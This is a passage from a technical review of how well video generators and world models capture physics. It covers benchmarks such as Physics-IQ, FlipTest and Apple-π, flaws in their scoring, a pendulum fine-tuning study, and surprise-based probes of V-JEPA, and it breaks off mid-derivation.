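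comma.ai then released both of the better policies to users. Over about two months, 500 people made more than 40,000 trips with each, and had the system switched on for about half the distance they drove. These figures show that policies from imperfect simulators can be good enough for drivers to use. They say little about how the policies handle rare situations, because the drivers were supervising and could take over at any time.

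## Video generators tested on filmed experiments and near-identical scenes

A robot simulator can produce convincing video even when it turns a missed grasp into a successful one. General-purpose video generators make similar mistakes, which researchers detect in two main ways. They compare the generated video with film of a real experiment, or they make a small change to the opening image that should change the outcome and check whether the generated outcome changes.

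### Physics-IQ

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 filmed experiments in mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism. In one experiment, a row of dominoes falls towards a rubber duck that interrupts the chain. Three fixed cameras recorded each experiment twice, giving 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives up to three seconds of video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome. It must then generate the next five seconds.

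The score depends mainly on where things move. In each video, real and generated, a program marks every pixel whose brightness changes by more than a set amount. It then divides the number of pixels marked in both videos by the number marked in either. If the real ball and the generated ball each cross 100 pixels, with 50 in common, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. The score uses three versions of this overlap. The first ignores timing, the second compares the videos frame by frame, and the third accounts for how long each place stays in motion. The score also includes squared error.

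Two real takes of the same experiment don't overlap perfectly, because friction and the exact release vary. Their average overlap was 0.68 when timing was ignored and 0.54 when it was included. The Physics-IQ score divides each of a model's three overlaps by the corresponding overlap between real takes, averages the results and subtracts any squared error beyond that between real takes. A second real take scores 100 per cent. For the generator Runway Gen 3, the three overlaps were about 30, 21 and 20 per cent of the real ones, and squared error lowered the score by about one point, to the published 22.8.

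In January 2025, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several opening frames scored highest, at 29.5 per cent. OpenAI's Sora came last of the eight models, with 10.0 per cent.

### Realism and physical accuracy

Motamed and colleagues also tested whether more realistic videos were more physically accurate. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that accepts video, pairs of real and generated clips and asked it to identify the generated one. Sora's videos were the most realistic by this measure, as Gemini identified only 55.6 per cent of them, where guessing would give 50. Gemini had the most success, at 86.9 per cent, with videos from a version of Lumiere that had the second-highest physics score. Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and physical accuracy was −0.46, which was not statistically significant.

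That is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.4. The correlation is negative only because of Sora, and is about +0.2 among the other seven. Sora lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which creates apparent motion across the frame but isn't a physical mistake.

The results show that realistic video can still be inaccurate. In one experiment, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Runway Gen 3 continues the scene with a candle that appears from nowhere as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it. The sequence is impossible, even though every frame is sharp and realistic. In an early trial, Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating, much as the models trained on coloured balls drifted towards familiar combinations.

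In the version published at the WACV computer-vision conference in 2026, Motamed and colleagues add two tests with human judges. In the first, people chose the more plausible of a real and a generated video, and they picked the generated one in only 3 of 200 trials. The second compared pairs of models. People preferred the model with the higher Physics-IQ score in three of four pairings, by 22 to 3, 19 to 6 and 16 to 9. In the other pairing, they preferred the lower-scoring model by 15 to 10, but the two scores were only 1.3 points apart. The score therefore matches human judgement when the differences are large, at least on the 25 experiments in this test.

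### Higher scores and a revised benchmark

*Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super scores 43.8 from a single image and 59.7 from a three-second clip, compared with early bests of 22.8 and 29.5 under the same conditions. Generating several videos and keeping the one that a separate reward model rates highest raises Cosmos3-Super's scores to 48.9 and 63.4. Training aimed at physics can also help. *Phantom* (2026) describes a generator that models physical dynamics together with the picture and scores 33.9 per cent higher from a single frame than the model it was built on.

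Some of the remaining shortfall came from the benchmark itself. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 reference videos and found unclear descriptions for 69. One description omitted the speed of a tennis ball heading for a rubber duck, so nobody could have known from a still picture how hard it would hit. In 59 videos, the program had counted movement that was not part of the experiment, such as the apparatus turning.

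After correcting these faults, Rädsch and colleagues compared six newer generators on the original and corrected benchmarks. Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order, so a small lead on the original benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third, partly because removing the irrelevant movement lowered its score the most. Later papers, such as *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026), use the corrected version.

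### When blur and stillness raise the score

Physics-IQ compares each generated video with one recording, although an experiment may have several possible outcomes. Li and Wang (2026) found in *What One Sample Cannot See* that this can give worse videos higher scores. When the generator CogVideoX removed noise in two steps instead of its usual 50, moving objects blurred and often stopped early, yet its official score rose from 30.1 to 35.6.

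This is partly because the average of the possible futures minimises squared error. An ideal diffusion model produces that average in its first step and narrows it to one future in later steps, so stopping early keeps the output close to the average.

The measures based on motion can also reward a video for not moving. If nothing moves in a frame of either video, the program counts the overlap as perfect. Suppose something will move in a given frame with probability p, and a model that draws the motion can expect an overlap of J when it does. Drawing no motion scores 1 − p on average, and drawing it scores pJ, so stillness wins whenever

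p < 1/(1 + J)

With J = 0.3, a model should draw motion only if it assigns that motion a probability of at least 77 per cent. As this argument predicts, Li and Wang found that CogVideoX's gain from two-step sampling came mainly from the 19 experiments in which the real scene was still for at least half the time. They detected no gain on the other 47.

The proposed solution is to generate two videos and score them with the kind of formula used to train the weather model FGN, applied to the distances between whole videos. This removes the advantage of making every video alike. Under two-step sampling, CogVideoX's average overlap with the recording rose only from 0.17 to 0.20, while the overlap between its own videos rose from 0.26 to 0.47. Its score on the new scale, where a model with the correct spread of outcomes would score about 1, fell from 0.74 to 0.61. All five generators in the study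 scored worse on this scale with two steps.

These results are compatible with real progress since 2025. Among the five generators with normal sampling, Wan 2.2 came first on both the official score and the corrected one. At least one generator also appears to use real information about motion. Giving Cosmos3-Nano the second of film that preceded the starting frame raised its corrected score by 0.10, while giving it repeated copies of the starting frame made no detectable difference. On a smaller set of scenes, shuffling the real frames removed much of the benefit.

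Li and Wang also point out that in 14 of the 66 experiments, the centre camera's two "takes" are copies of the same file. Different takes from that camera overlap by about 0.44 on average, but counting the copies as perfect matches raises the average to about 0.56. The official score divides by this average, so the copies lower generators' scores on that camera by roughly a fifth.

### Scenes on either side of a tipping point

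Comparing a generated video with a recording can't easily distinguish a model that understands the scene from one that produces a typical outcome. If most boxes near a table edge stay put, a generator that always shows the box staying put will often match the recording. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The Flip Test* by using pairs of almost identical pictures with opposite outcomes.

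Each scene has a margin, m, which decides what happens. The event occurs if m is above zero and not if it is below. For a box at the edge of a desk, m is the distance of its centre of mass past the edge. For a ball resting on a pipe, it is the width of the opening minus the width of the ball. For a chain lying partly over a table edge, the margin follows from a short calculation. If a fraction f of its weight hangs down, the pull is proportional to f, and the greatest friction on the rest is proportional to μ(1 − f), where μ measures how rough the table is. The chain slides when

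f > μ/(1 + μ)

With μ = 0.5, the value in the simulations, that is one third.

The benchmark, FlipTest, has three levels:

1. The first uses 300 minimal pairs, with one picture on each side of the boundary. Half come from a physics simulator and half are realistic pictures of everyday scenes.
2. The second adds control steps of equal size. A box might have 38, 46, 54 or 62 per cent of its width over the edge. Each step shifts it by the same amount, but only the step from 46 to 54 changes the outcome.
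3. The third sweeps through 30 positions on both sides of the boundary, to find out where a model's predictions change and how sharply.

A generator receives one picture and a prompt that names both possible outcomes. For the simulated box, the prompt also mentions that the result depends on how far the box overhangs. The generator makes one video, and two Gemini language models independently label the outcome it shows. A pair of scenes counts as solved only if both labels match the correct outcome for both videos.

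None of the 11 generators did well. Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 came first, solving 31.3 per cent of the real pairs and 5.3 per cent of the simulated ones, or 18.3 per cent overall. CogVideoX1.5 came last with 5.7 per cent. Despite its high Physics-IQ score, Cosmos3-Super solved only 13.7 per cent, compared with 10.7 per cent for the smaller Cosmos3-Nano. A version of Wan 2.2 trained further on visual reasoning solved 14.0 per cent, no better than the original.

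### Why repetition scores below chance

Random guessing would solve 25 per cent of pairs, since each of the two guesses has an even chance of being right. More generally, if a generator ignores the margin and shows the event with probability q every time, it solves a pair with probability

q(1 − q)

This is 25 per cent when q is one half, but only about 5 per cent when q is 0.95, and zero when the generator always shows the same outcome. A generator that shows one outcome much more often than the other would therefore be expected to score below chance, so such a score doesn't mean that the generator reads the scene backwards.

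The results for individual pairs confirm this explanation. The table adds up the counts that Luo and colleagues give for all 11 generators.

| Result | Simulated pairs | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes correct | 60 (4%) | 307 (19%) |
| Same outcome for both pictures | 857 (52%) | 912 (55%) |
| Outcomes the wrong way round | 42 (3%) | 55 (3%) |
| At least one video unclear | 237 (14%) | 38 (2%) |
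| Judges disagreed | 454 (28%) | 338 (20%) |

Among the pairs whose outcomes both judges could make out and agreed on, the generators showed the same outcome in both videos for 89 per cent of simulated pairs and 72 per cent of real ones. They solved only 6 per cent of the simulated pairs and 24 per cent of the real ones. Counting unclear videos as failures therefore lowers the overall scores, but it isn't the main reason they are low.

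When the generators showed different outcomes for the two scenes in a pair, they had them the right way round for 85 per cent of real pairs (307 right, 55 wrong) but only 59 per cent of simulated pairs, which is not clearly better than chance. So the generators do get some relevant information from the realistic pictures, though they seldom use it to show different outcomes.

The control steps test the simulated scenes more strictly. A generator that responded to the margin would change its outcome more often on the step that crosses the boundary than on the control steps. The difference was between −7 and +7 percentage points for every generator, and none was distinguishable from zero. In the sweeps, which covered three of the video generators and one image generator, the event was at most 6 percentage points more common on the side of the boundary where it should happen. The curves stayed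 flat even far from the boundary, so the generators had not simply misplaced the boundary.

### Reading the scene and drawing the outcome

To produce the right video, a generator has to get the margin from the picture, predict the outcome and draw it. Luo and colleagues tried to find out which step was failing.

The researchers first checked that the pictures contain enough information by giving the same control pictures to Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a language model that accepts images, and having it answer in words. Its answer changed on 61 per cent of the steps that crossed the boundary and 15 per cent of those that didn't. They then tested a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, in three ways: answering directly, writing code to measure the picture before answering, and using its measurements to rebuild the scene in a physics simulator.

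| Method | Real pairs solved | Sweep pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Direct answer | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| Measurement with code | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| Measurement and simulation | over 91% | 98.1% |

Only 38 per cent of the direct answers were correct at the positions nearest the boundary, because the model tended to give one answer in each task. For example, it predicted that 42 blocks resting on a slope would slide. Measuring removed nearly all such errors and was 94 per cent accurate even at these positions. Ambiguity in the pixels doesn't explain the generators' failures here, though Kang and colleagues found such ambiguity in close cases with their falling balls.

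Running the simulator changed only 4 of 761 answers. The physics was easy once the language model had measured the scene, but measuring took more than ten minutes per picture on average.

Finally, Luo and colleagues told the video generators what should happen. For example, the prompt for a box now said that it tips over the edge, instead of naming both possibilities. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 then solved 73.7 per cent of pairs, up from 18.3 per cent, and every other generator improved too. Gemini could therefore draw both outcomes correctly in about three-quarters of the pairs, but it rarely chose the right outcome for each picture without help. In the remaining quarter, it failed to draw the outcomes correctly or to follow the prompt. These failures were more common in simulated scenes, where it solved 60.7 per cent of pairs, than in real ones, where it solved 86.7 per cent.

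This is good evidence that the best generator's main difficulty comes before drawing. It is weaker evidence for Luo and colleagues' more specific conclusion that video generators fail mainly at reading the state. A generator that is told the outcome no longer needs to read the margin or know the rule that connects it to the outcome, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two was missing. The measurements show that a language model already knew the rule and had trouble mainly with reading the scene. Giving a video generator the margin but not the outcome would separate the two explanations, but nobody ran that test. The experiments also examine only the finished videos, so they can't show whether the generator represents the margin internally without using it to draw.

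### Judges, single videos and edited photographs

The automated judges make mistakes. They agreed on the label for 85.8 per cent of the videos, and one of them matched human labels on 79 per cent of a sample of 600. These errors lower every generator's score, because a pair counts only if both videos are read correctly. But Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 scored 86.7 per cent on the real pairs when it was given the outcome, according to a single judge of the same kind, so misreading can't account for most of the failures. The judges, the top generator and the language models in the comparison all come from Google, as do most of the researchers. Any bias in the judges towards Google's own videos would have raised the best score.

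Misreadings matter more for the control steps. Luo and colleagues argue that errors affect all the steps alike, which is true of the flip rates but not of the gap between them. If a judge confuses the two outcomes at random with probability ε, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2ε)². If all the disagreement with human labels were of this kind, ε would be 0.21 and the measured gap would be about a third of the true one. A generator as selective as Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had a gap of 46 points, would still have shown a gap of about 15 points, but the test could have missed a weaker response.

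Each generator also made only one video per picture, and another random start might have given a different outcome. If a generator showed a box falling 40 per cent of the time on one side of the boundary and 60 per cent on the other, a single pair would be weak evidence of the difference, but the totals average over hundreds of videos. The sweeps would have shown a 20-point shift in the three video generators they covered.

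Only 59 of the 300 pictures in the benchmark's "real" half come from filmed events with a recorded outcome. The other 241 are edited photographs or staged synthetic pictures, for which the researchers inferred the outcome from how they made the picture. Many of these have outcomes that are easy to predict. In one task, a brush is either loaded with paint or clean. In another, a hand holds either the smaller or the larger of two cups above the other. A generator can get such cases right from familiar associations. The generators averaged 52.7 per cent on the cup task, which was the easiest, and 4.5 per cent on objects at a table edge.

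The simulated pictures are a cleaner test because only the margin changes within a pair, but they look less like the video that the generators trained on. That mismatch can't fully explain the generators' failures, since language models handled the pictures well. The differences were not always tiny either. The centre of mass of the 20 cm box was between 0.8 and 4.5 cm from the edge, and no generator solved any of the 15 box pairs.

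None of the generators had been trained on these tasks, so the results reflect only what they learned from general video training. A video model trained on one particular system can do much better, as the pendulum in the next section shows. Luo and colleagues suggest showing a generator a matched pair from another scene before each test, or using such pairs for training, but they have tried neither.

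### Several laws in turn

*Apple-π* (2026) comes closer to separating reading from reasoning, because it writes the physical quantities on the opening picture. Labels next to the objects give values such as mass, starting velocity and the angle of a slope. The benchmark has 400 cases of falling, sliding, circling and colliding objects, of which 243 are simulated and 157 filmed. Each case has three stages:

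- In perception, the model copies the labels and isolates the objects.
- In formulation, it picks the right formula from four and draws the scene at a given later moment.
- In deduction, it generates the whole motion.

Even with the quantities supplied, the best of five video generators, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473 out of 1 across all the tasks and only 0.315 on generating the motion. In one failure, a generator kept the arrow for the starting velocity in the picture but sent the object in the wrong direction. Moving the quantities from the picture into the prompt hardly changed the average score of another generator, Veo 3.1, so difficulty reading the labels doesn't explain its low score. These results give reason to doubt that measuring the scene better would be enough to fix video generators.

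Some of the cases combine laws, for example when an object slides down a slope and then flies through the air. Suppose a ball slides without friction down a ramp of height h, leaves the edge of a table horizontally and falls a further distance H. Its speed at the edge is √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the fall takes a time √(2H/g). It therefore lands at a distance

√(2gh) × √(2H/g) = 2√(hH)

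from the table. With a ramp of 0.2 metres and a table of 0.8 metres, that is 0.8 metres. A generator could draw a believable slide followed by a believable fall, but if the ball lost half its speed at the edge, it would land 0.4 metres away. The speed at the end of one stage has to be the starting speed of the next.

The table shows the average scores by type of case.

| Generator | Gravity | Collisions | Rest or steady motion | Several laws |
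|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.389 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.347 | 0.375 | 0.459 | 0.387 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.288 | 0.314 | 0.420 | 0.235 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.245 | 0.274 | 0.344 | 0.200 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.272 | 0.183 |

*Apple-π* attributes the lower scores in the last column to a failure to carry the state from one law to the next. The evidence for this is mixed. Three of the generators did worst on combined cases, but VBVR-Wan2.2 did better on them than on gravity or collisions, and HunyuanVideo did better on them than on gravity. The scores also average all the tasks, including copying labels and writing out formulas. A crowded scene could make those two tasks harder even if a generator carried the state perfectly.

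Much of the benchmark also tests how well a generator can write text. VBVR-Wan2.2 scored 0.923 for copying labels but 0.001 for the formula task, which requires three lines of text on a plain white background. That formula score can't show whether the generator has learned anything about the law. Two image generators, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, scored above 0.8 on formulas but only about 0.41 on the motion, which they drew as a series of still pictures. Choosing the right equation evidently didn't ensure that they could draw the resulting motion.

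In *Apple-π*, the video generators did slightly better on simulated cases than on filmed ones, the reverse of the FlipTest result. This is probably because the filmed scenes in *Apple-π* use the same simple shapes and laws as the simulated ones but are harder to track, while many of the realistic pairs in FlipTest contain familiar visual clues to the outcome. A direct test of whether generators carry an object's state over from one physical law to the next would measure its velocity just before and just after the switch. *Apple-π* already estimates velocities for its motion score, but doesn't report them separately at that point.

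## A pendulum in an earthquake: a case where the laws were learned

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, fine-tuned six video generators on one physical system, an object hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They used the usual diffusion loss, with no term for any physical law. Five of the six learned to reproduce the object's resonance, its path along a circle and the slight slowing of its largest swings. Three of the six, Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Cosmos3-Nano, had done badly in the paired-scene tests by Luo and colleagues.

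### The lamp and its equation

The training set contained 5,206 simulated videos, each showing 12 seconds of a pendant lamp from the side against a black background. The shaking came from 91 earthquake records, passed through models of 15 buildings. The lamp obeys

θ̈ + 2ζω θ̇ + ω² sin θ = −(ü/L) cos θ

θ is the angle between the rod and the vertical. One dot means a rate of change and two dots an acceleration. The term ω² sin θ is gravity pulling the lamp back, with ω² = g/L, where L is the length of string on which a small weight would swing with the same period as the lamp. L therefore depends on how the lamp's mass is spread out. The term 2ζω θ̇ is damping, which is so weak (ζ = 0.005) that a free swing shrinks by about 3 per cent in two seconds.

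On the right-hand side, u is the ceiling's sideways position. The minus sign appears because the lamp lags to the left when the ceiling accelerates to the right. The factor cos θ appears because only the part of the acceleration at right angles to the rod can turn it.

Each model received the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, 120 readings per second of the ceiling's position, and two lengths that determine the lamp's period. It generated two seconds of video, then used that as the history for the next two. Li and colleagues left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only small added parts. Before this training, no model produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

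Two features of the task made it hard to score well with a shortcut. First, the lamp's recent motion and the shaking almost completely determine what happens next, so the average future, which minimises squared error, is close to the true one rather than a blur. Second, earthquake shaking is irregular, so the lamp's past motion is much less useful for predicting the ceiling's next movement than a car's past motion was for predicting its plan in the driving recordings. A model that ignored the shaking would therefore have a high loss.

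### Resonance, the arc and the slower large swings

The three tests of the learned laws each need a more complete version of the physics. Resonance needs only the small-angle version of the equation, in which sin θ is replaced by θ. If the tracked point on the lamp is a distance L below the pivot and damping is negligible, the lamp moves

1/(1 − Ω²)

times as far as the ceiling, where Ω is the frequency of the shaking divided by the lamp's natural frequency. At half the natural frequency, the lamp moves a third further than the ceiling. Near Ω = 1 it swings widely, and at twice the natural frequency it moves only a third as far, in the opposite direction. All six models reproduced this pattern, with errors of 0.1 to 6 per cent near resonance.

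The second test concerns height. A rigid rod of length D keeps the lamp on a circle, so when it is a distance x to one side of the pivot, it must have risen by

D − √(D² − x²)

A lamp on a one-metre rod rises 13 centimetres when it swings half a metre sideways. The shaking is purely horizontal, so no input gives the rise. Li and colleagues scored how far each model's lamp was from the circle, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is a lamp that moves sideways correctly but never rises. Five models stayed below 0.5. SANA-Video 2.0 scored 0.64 for swings of 10 to 30 degrees, raising the lamp at the right moments but not to the right height.

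The third effect is subtler. At 60 degrees, sin θ is 17 per cent smaller than θ, so gravity pulls a widely swinging lamp back less strongly than the small-angle equation implies, and the swing takes longer. With the starting angle θ₀ in radians, the period is

T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing. From 10 to 60 degrees, the period grows by 7.1 per cent. For a lamp with L = 1 metre, that is about 0.14 seconds per swing, or between three and four frames.

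To measure this, Li and colleagues showed each model two seconds of a true swing, then had it continue the swing with no shaking to impose a rhythm. At both 45 and 60 degrees, five models passed, meaning that their period was closer to the true one than to the constant period of the small-angle equation. Their median results ranged from 60 to 132 per cent of the true lengthening. They had therefore learned to lengthen the period for wide swings, but not always by the right amount.

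A model could pass by copying the period from the two seconds it was shown. To check for copying, Li and colleagues replaced those two seconds with an artificial swing that ended in the same frame but had the small-angle period. A model that copied would then have shown no lengthening of the period at large angles. The lengthening fell by only 2 to 20 percentage points, and the difference faded within six seconds.

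| Model | Sideways error (mm) | Resonance | Arc | Longer period, after 2 s of motion | Longer period, from one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 18.7 | yes | yes | yes | in 3 of 4 runs |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 22.3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Helios | 24.3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 24.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kandinsky World Model 1.0 | 25.7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 62.0 | yes | no | no | no |

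One pixel covers 20.4 millimetres, so Wan's average error was less than a pixel. SANA's encoder keeps half as many time steps per second as the others, which probably explains much of its larger error.

The lengthening of the period accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in training, and most of that came from the 1 per cent of two-second clips in which the lamp swung beyond 45 degrees. Though weak, this signal corresponds to about 9 per cent of the displacement itself, a much larger share than the fine ripples that the fluid emulators neglected.

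### Changing the earthquake halfway through

Li and colleagues also took 24 cases absent from training and halved, switched or stopped the shaking after six seconds, producing 63 altered versions. They compared the change in the generated motion with the change in the true motion. They counted a model as following an alteration if its error was less than half the size of the true change and the two changes were positively correlated. Wan followed 60 of the 63, SANA followed 27, and the other four followed between 53 and 63.

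Replaying training videos can't explain this. The original and altered versions have the same first six seconds, so a model that replayed whichever video best matched the lamp's past motion would continue both the same way. Matching the shaking too wouldn't help, because no training record contains such an edit.

The test is weaker evidence against blending. At small angles the equation is linear, so the response to two shakings added together is the sum of the separate responses. A model that combined remembered responses in the right proportions would be correct, and would effectively have learned the small-angle law. Blending would predict the wrong period for large swings, so the third test is better evidence that five models did more than blend.

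### Starting from a single frame

A single frame shows the lamp's angle but not its speed. When Li and colleagues released the lamp from a single frame at 10 or 20 degrees, close to the hanging position in which every training video began, each model made it swing in at least 78 of 80 releases. From 60 degrees, Hunyuan and Helios left it motionless at an angle in all 40 releases. The other models made it move, but all except Wan mostly shrank the swing or got its period wrong. In three models, the swings from a single frame mostly grew over time, which is impossible without a source of energy.

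But if Hunyuan is first given two seconds of motion ending in that same position, the lamp swings at once, with a period that lengthens correctly. The model had learned the law but failed to set up the state needed to apply it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Frozen in a Frame* that no encoder can recover speed from one sharp frame unless position already determines it. They could read positions from the released model LeWM's summary of a frame with an R² of at least 0.94, but velocities no better than chance. Even if a model can't tell the lamp's speed, keeping the lamp still throughout the video is wrong, because gravity will move a lamp at 60 degrees whatever its starting speed. Hunyuan may also have a general bias towards stillness, because after the extra training most of its previously moving videos on a standard benchmark became still. Helios froze the lamp without showing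 that bias, so the unfamiliar starting position is probably the main cause.

Video generators without special training have similar trouble with real footage. In *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored generated continuations of filmed experiments on whether they fitted the equations of motion and conserved quantities such as energy. Cosmos-Predict2 scored 0.59 when it received several frames, compared with 0.50 for generation from one frame. Pendulums were among the hardest cases, and two of the generators often left objects motionless.

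### Carrying the state forward

A model can know the law, start from the right state and still lose that state during a rollout. The lamp models have no separate record of angle or speed, so each two-second window has to recover them from the frames that the model has just drawn. If e(w) is the error in the state at the start of window w, then roughly

e(w+1) = J e(w) + ξ(w)

where J describes how the lamp's motion carries an old error forward and ξ(w) is the new error from that window. Damping removes only 2 to 4 per cent of an old error in two seconds, so nearly all of it remains. Independent errors would partly cancel and grow with the square root of the number of windows. The measured error grew almost in proportion to that number, partly because each window added a small lag that the next one inherited.

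Li and colleagues then changed the past frames given to the model. Replacing the model's own frames with true ones removed 61 to 76 per cent of the sideways error after the first window. Repeating the last true frame, which keeps the lamp's position but hides its motion, made the errors about ten times larger than they were with a true history. Redrawing the model's own swing as clean images hardly changed the error, so the rollouts drifted because the motion was slightly wrong, not because the images degraded.

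Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that errors in a model's estimate of the state can make its forecasts wrong even when its dynamics are perfect. They gave a model the exact rules for a pole balanced on a cart but made its state estimates slightly inaccurate. Its long forecasts were then badly wrong, although probes could still read the state well and the controller could still earn a high reward.

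The lamp models trained with teacher forcing, so they never received a lagging history. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes diffusion forcing, which adds a different amount of noise to each frame so that a model learns to work from imperfect histories. Li and colleagues suggest training a model on its own rollouts, but they did not test whether this would help the lamp models.

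The length of each step did matter. When a model kept less than two seconds of each new window before starting the next, the lamp's damping rose, up to about twofold for Wan. Numerical physics simulations have the same weakness, since their artificial damping can depend on the time step.

### Brief impacts

To see whether the result holds for other systems, Li and colleagues trained one version of Wan on the lamp, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on a shaking floor. The generated block lifted off at the right time, and its rocking correctly slowed at larger angles. But a real block abruptly loses some speed each time it hits the floor, and the generated block lost only 31 per cent as much. If each impact should remove 10 per cent of the speed, a real block would keep 35 per cent of its speed after ten impacts, and the generated one would keep 73 per cent.

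True videos kept the full loss of speed after being encoded and decoded, so the encoder wasn't at fault. Supplying true histories reduced the block's overall error by about a fifth, but the loss of speed was still less than half its true size. Li and colleagues think the difference may be that the lengthening of the period affects every large swing, while an impact is over almost at once. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists mistimed contacts among the small errors that build up in rollouts, so this weakness could matter a great deal for robots that handle objects.

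### How far the result transfers

The most important limit is that the models received the ceiling's motion as an input for the whole forecast. This makes a clean counterfactual test possible, but ordinary footage seldom comes with a record of the forces acting in it. A model trained on home videos would have to infer both the forces and the response to them.

The models evidently took a lamp's length mainly from the picture rather than from the two numeric lengths. When Li and colleagues gave the same numeric length for every lamp, the generated swings still matched the lamps' true lengths, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. When two or three objects hung in one scene, each swung at its own period, although the numbers described only one length. Wan also produced accurate swings for lamps outside the training range. Its median error in length was at most 6.3 per cent, while the nearest training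 lengths were 14 to 17 per cent away, so it did not default to a length from training, as the coloured-ball models often did with familiar values.

Some models did learn a shortcut from the fixed view. Every training video had the pivot in the centre. When Li and colleagues moved it 750 millimetres to one side, four of the six models drew the lamp too close to the centre, by medians of 75 to 288 millimetres. The other two, Wan and Kandinsky, adjusted to the new position. Wan also made a lamp in a real photograph swing in time with the equation under six unfamiliar earthquakes. This is encouraging, but the test used only one photograph.

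Much of this flexibility seems to come from earlier training on general video. Two networks trained from scratch on the lamp videos had about half Wan's error on similar cases and learned the longer period. But they distorted the lamp when started from a single frame at a large angle, and they merged three lamps into one in the middle of the picture. Other studies also found that a pretrained generator can learn a lot from a little simulated footage. In *PISA Experiments* (2025), training on 5,000 simulated videos was enough for Open-Sora to beat every other generator tested at predicting how objects fall, and starting from the pretrained model worked better than starting from random settings. *Force Prompting* reports that generators trained on synthetic videos of a few objects learned to respond to forces in a much wider range of scenes.

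A lamp has only one angle to track, and more complicated systems may be much harder. In *ACWM-Phys*, the error in the moving parts of the picture rose by a factor of 1.6 when a two-joint arm had to reach unfamiliar places, and by a factor of four for a seven-joint robot arm. The error for cloth pushed over a ball was larger on familiar cases than the error for either arm on unfamiliar ones.

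## Physical information inside models whose videos break the rules

A generator that wrongly shows a box staying on the edge of a table might still encode the overhang internally, but Motamed et al. and Luo et al. judged only finished videos. Other researchers have examined what happens inside networks as they process clips of possible and impossible events.

### Surprise at impossible events

The clips come from violation of expectation, a method for studying infants. A ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops, the ball is either there or gone. If infants look longer at the empty space, they probably expected the ball to still exist.

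Garrido, Ballas and colleagues applied this method to V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). V-JEPA predicts learned features of a video instead of its pixels. Training hides a large part of each clip. An encoder summarizes the visible part as numbers called features, and a predictor uses them to estimate the features of the hidden part. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the target values. Because the encoder is also trained, its features can leave out unpredictable details such as the flicker of leaves.

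To test the network, Garrido and colleagues had it predict the features of upcoming frames and measured its surprise:

surprise = Σ |predicted feature − actual feature|

They averaged this over each clip. A pair counted as correct if the impossible clip had the higher average, so the test needed no labels or extra training. V-JEPA was right on 98 per cent of pairs in IntPhys and 66 per cent in GRASP, which are both simulated, and on 62 per cent in InfLevel-lab, which is filmed. Guessing would get 50 per cent. VideoMAEv2, which fills in hidden pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each physical property, the researchers used the number of past frames that gave each model its best score, which raises all the scores somewhat.

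V-JEPA learned more about whether objects persist than about how they affect each other. On GRASP, a smaller version of V-JEPA beat untrained networks on object permanence and support but was not significantly better on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the low frame rate is the main cause.

Comparing pairs also makes the task much easier. On the IntPhys clips about object permanence, a violation raised the average surprise by about 0.008, from a base of 0.56. Ordinary differences between clips were larger, with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016. Comparing two versions of the same scene removes most of that variation. On the benchmark's private test set, average surprise was higher for the impossible clip in 99.7 per cent of object-permanence pairs, but in only 62 per cent of comparisons between clips from different scenes. Scoring each clip by its most surprising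 moment raised the 62 per cent to 81 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for people.

Surprise can also reflect how hard a clip is to predict, regardless of its physics. In some InfLevel scenes, a cup has no bottom, but only an earlier clip shows this, and V-JEPA can't remember that clip. When Garrido and colleagues relabelled these scenes as if every cup had a bottom, V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of untrained networks. Extra motion is harder for any network to predict, and the clips relabelled "impossible" have more of it. In those clips, the object falls through the cup and bounces on the table, while almost nothing moves in the possible ones.

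### Running a generator backwards

Garrido and colleagues concluded that predicting features is the key to learning intuitive physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, from June 2026, challenges this with evidence from the video generators Wan, CogVideoX and LTX. Newer versions of Wan and CogVideoX did badly on Luo and colleagues' paired scenes.

A generator normally starts from noise and produces its own video, so researchers need another way to have it process a benchmark clip. Let Z(t) be the compressed video at stage t, where t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the finished video. The network outputs a velocity v, and generation takes repeated small steps of length h:

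Z(t + h) = Z(t) + h v(Z(t), t)

Reverse sampling starts from a real clip and subtracts the steps:

Z(t − h) ≈ Z(t) − h v(Z(t), t)

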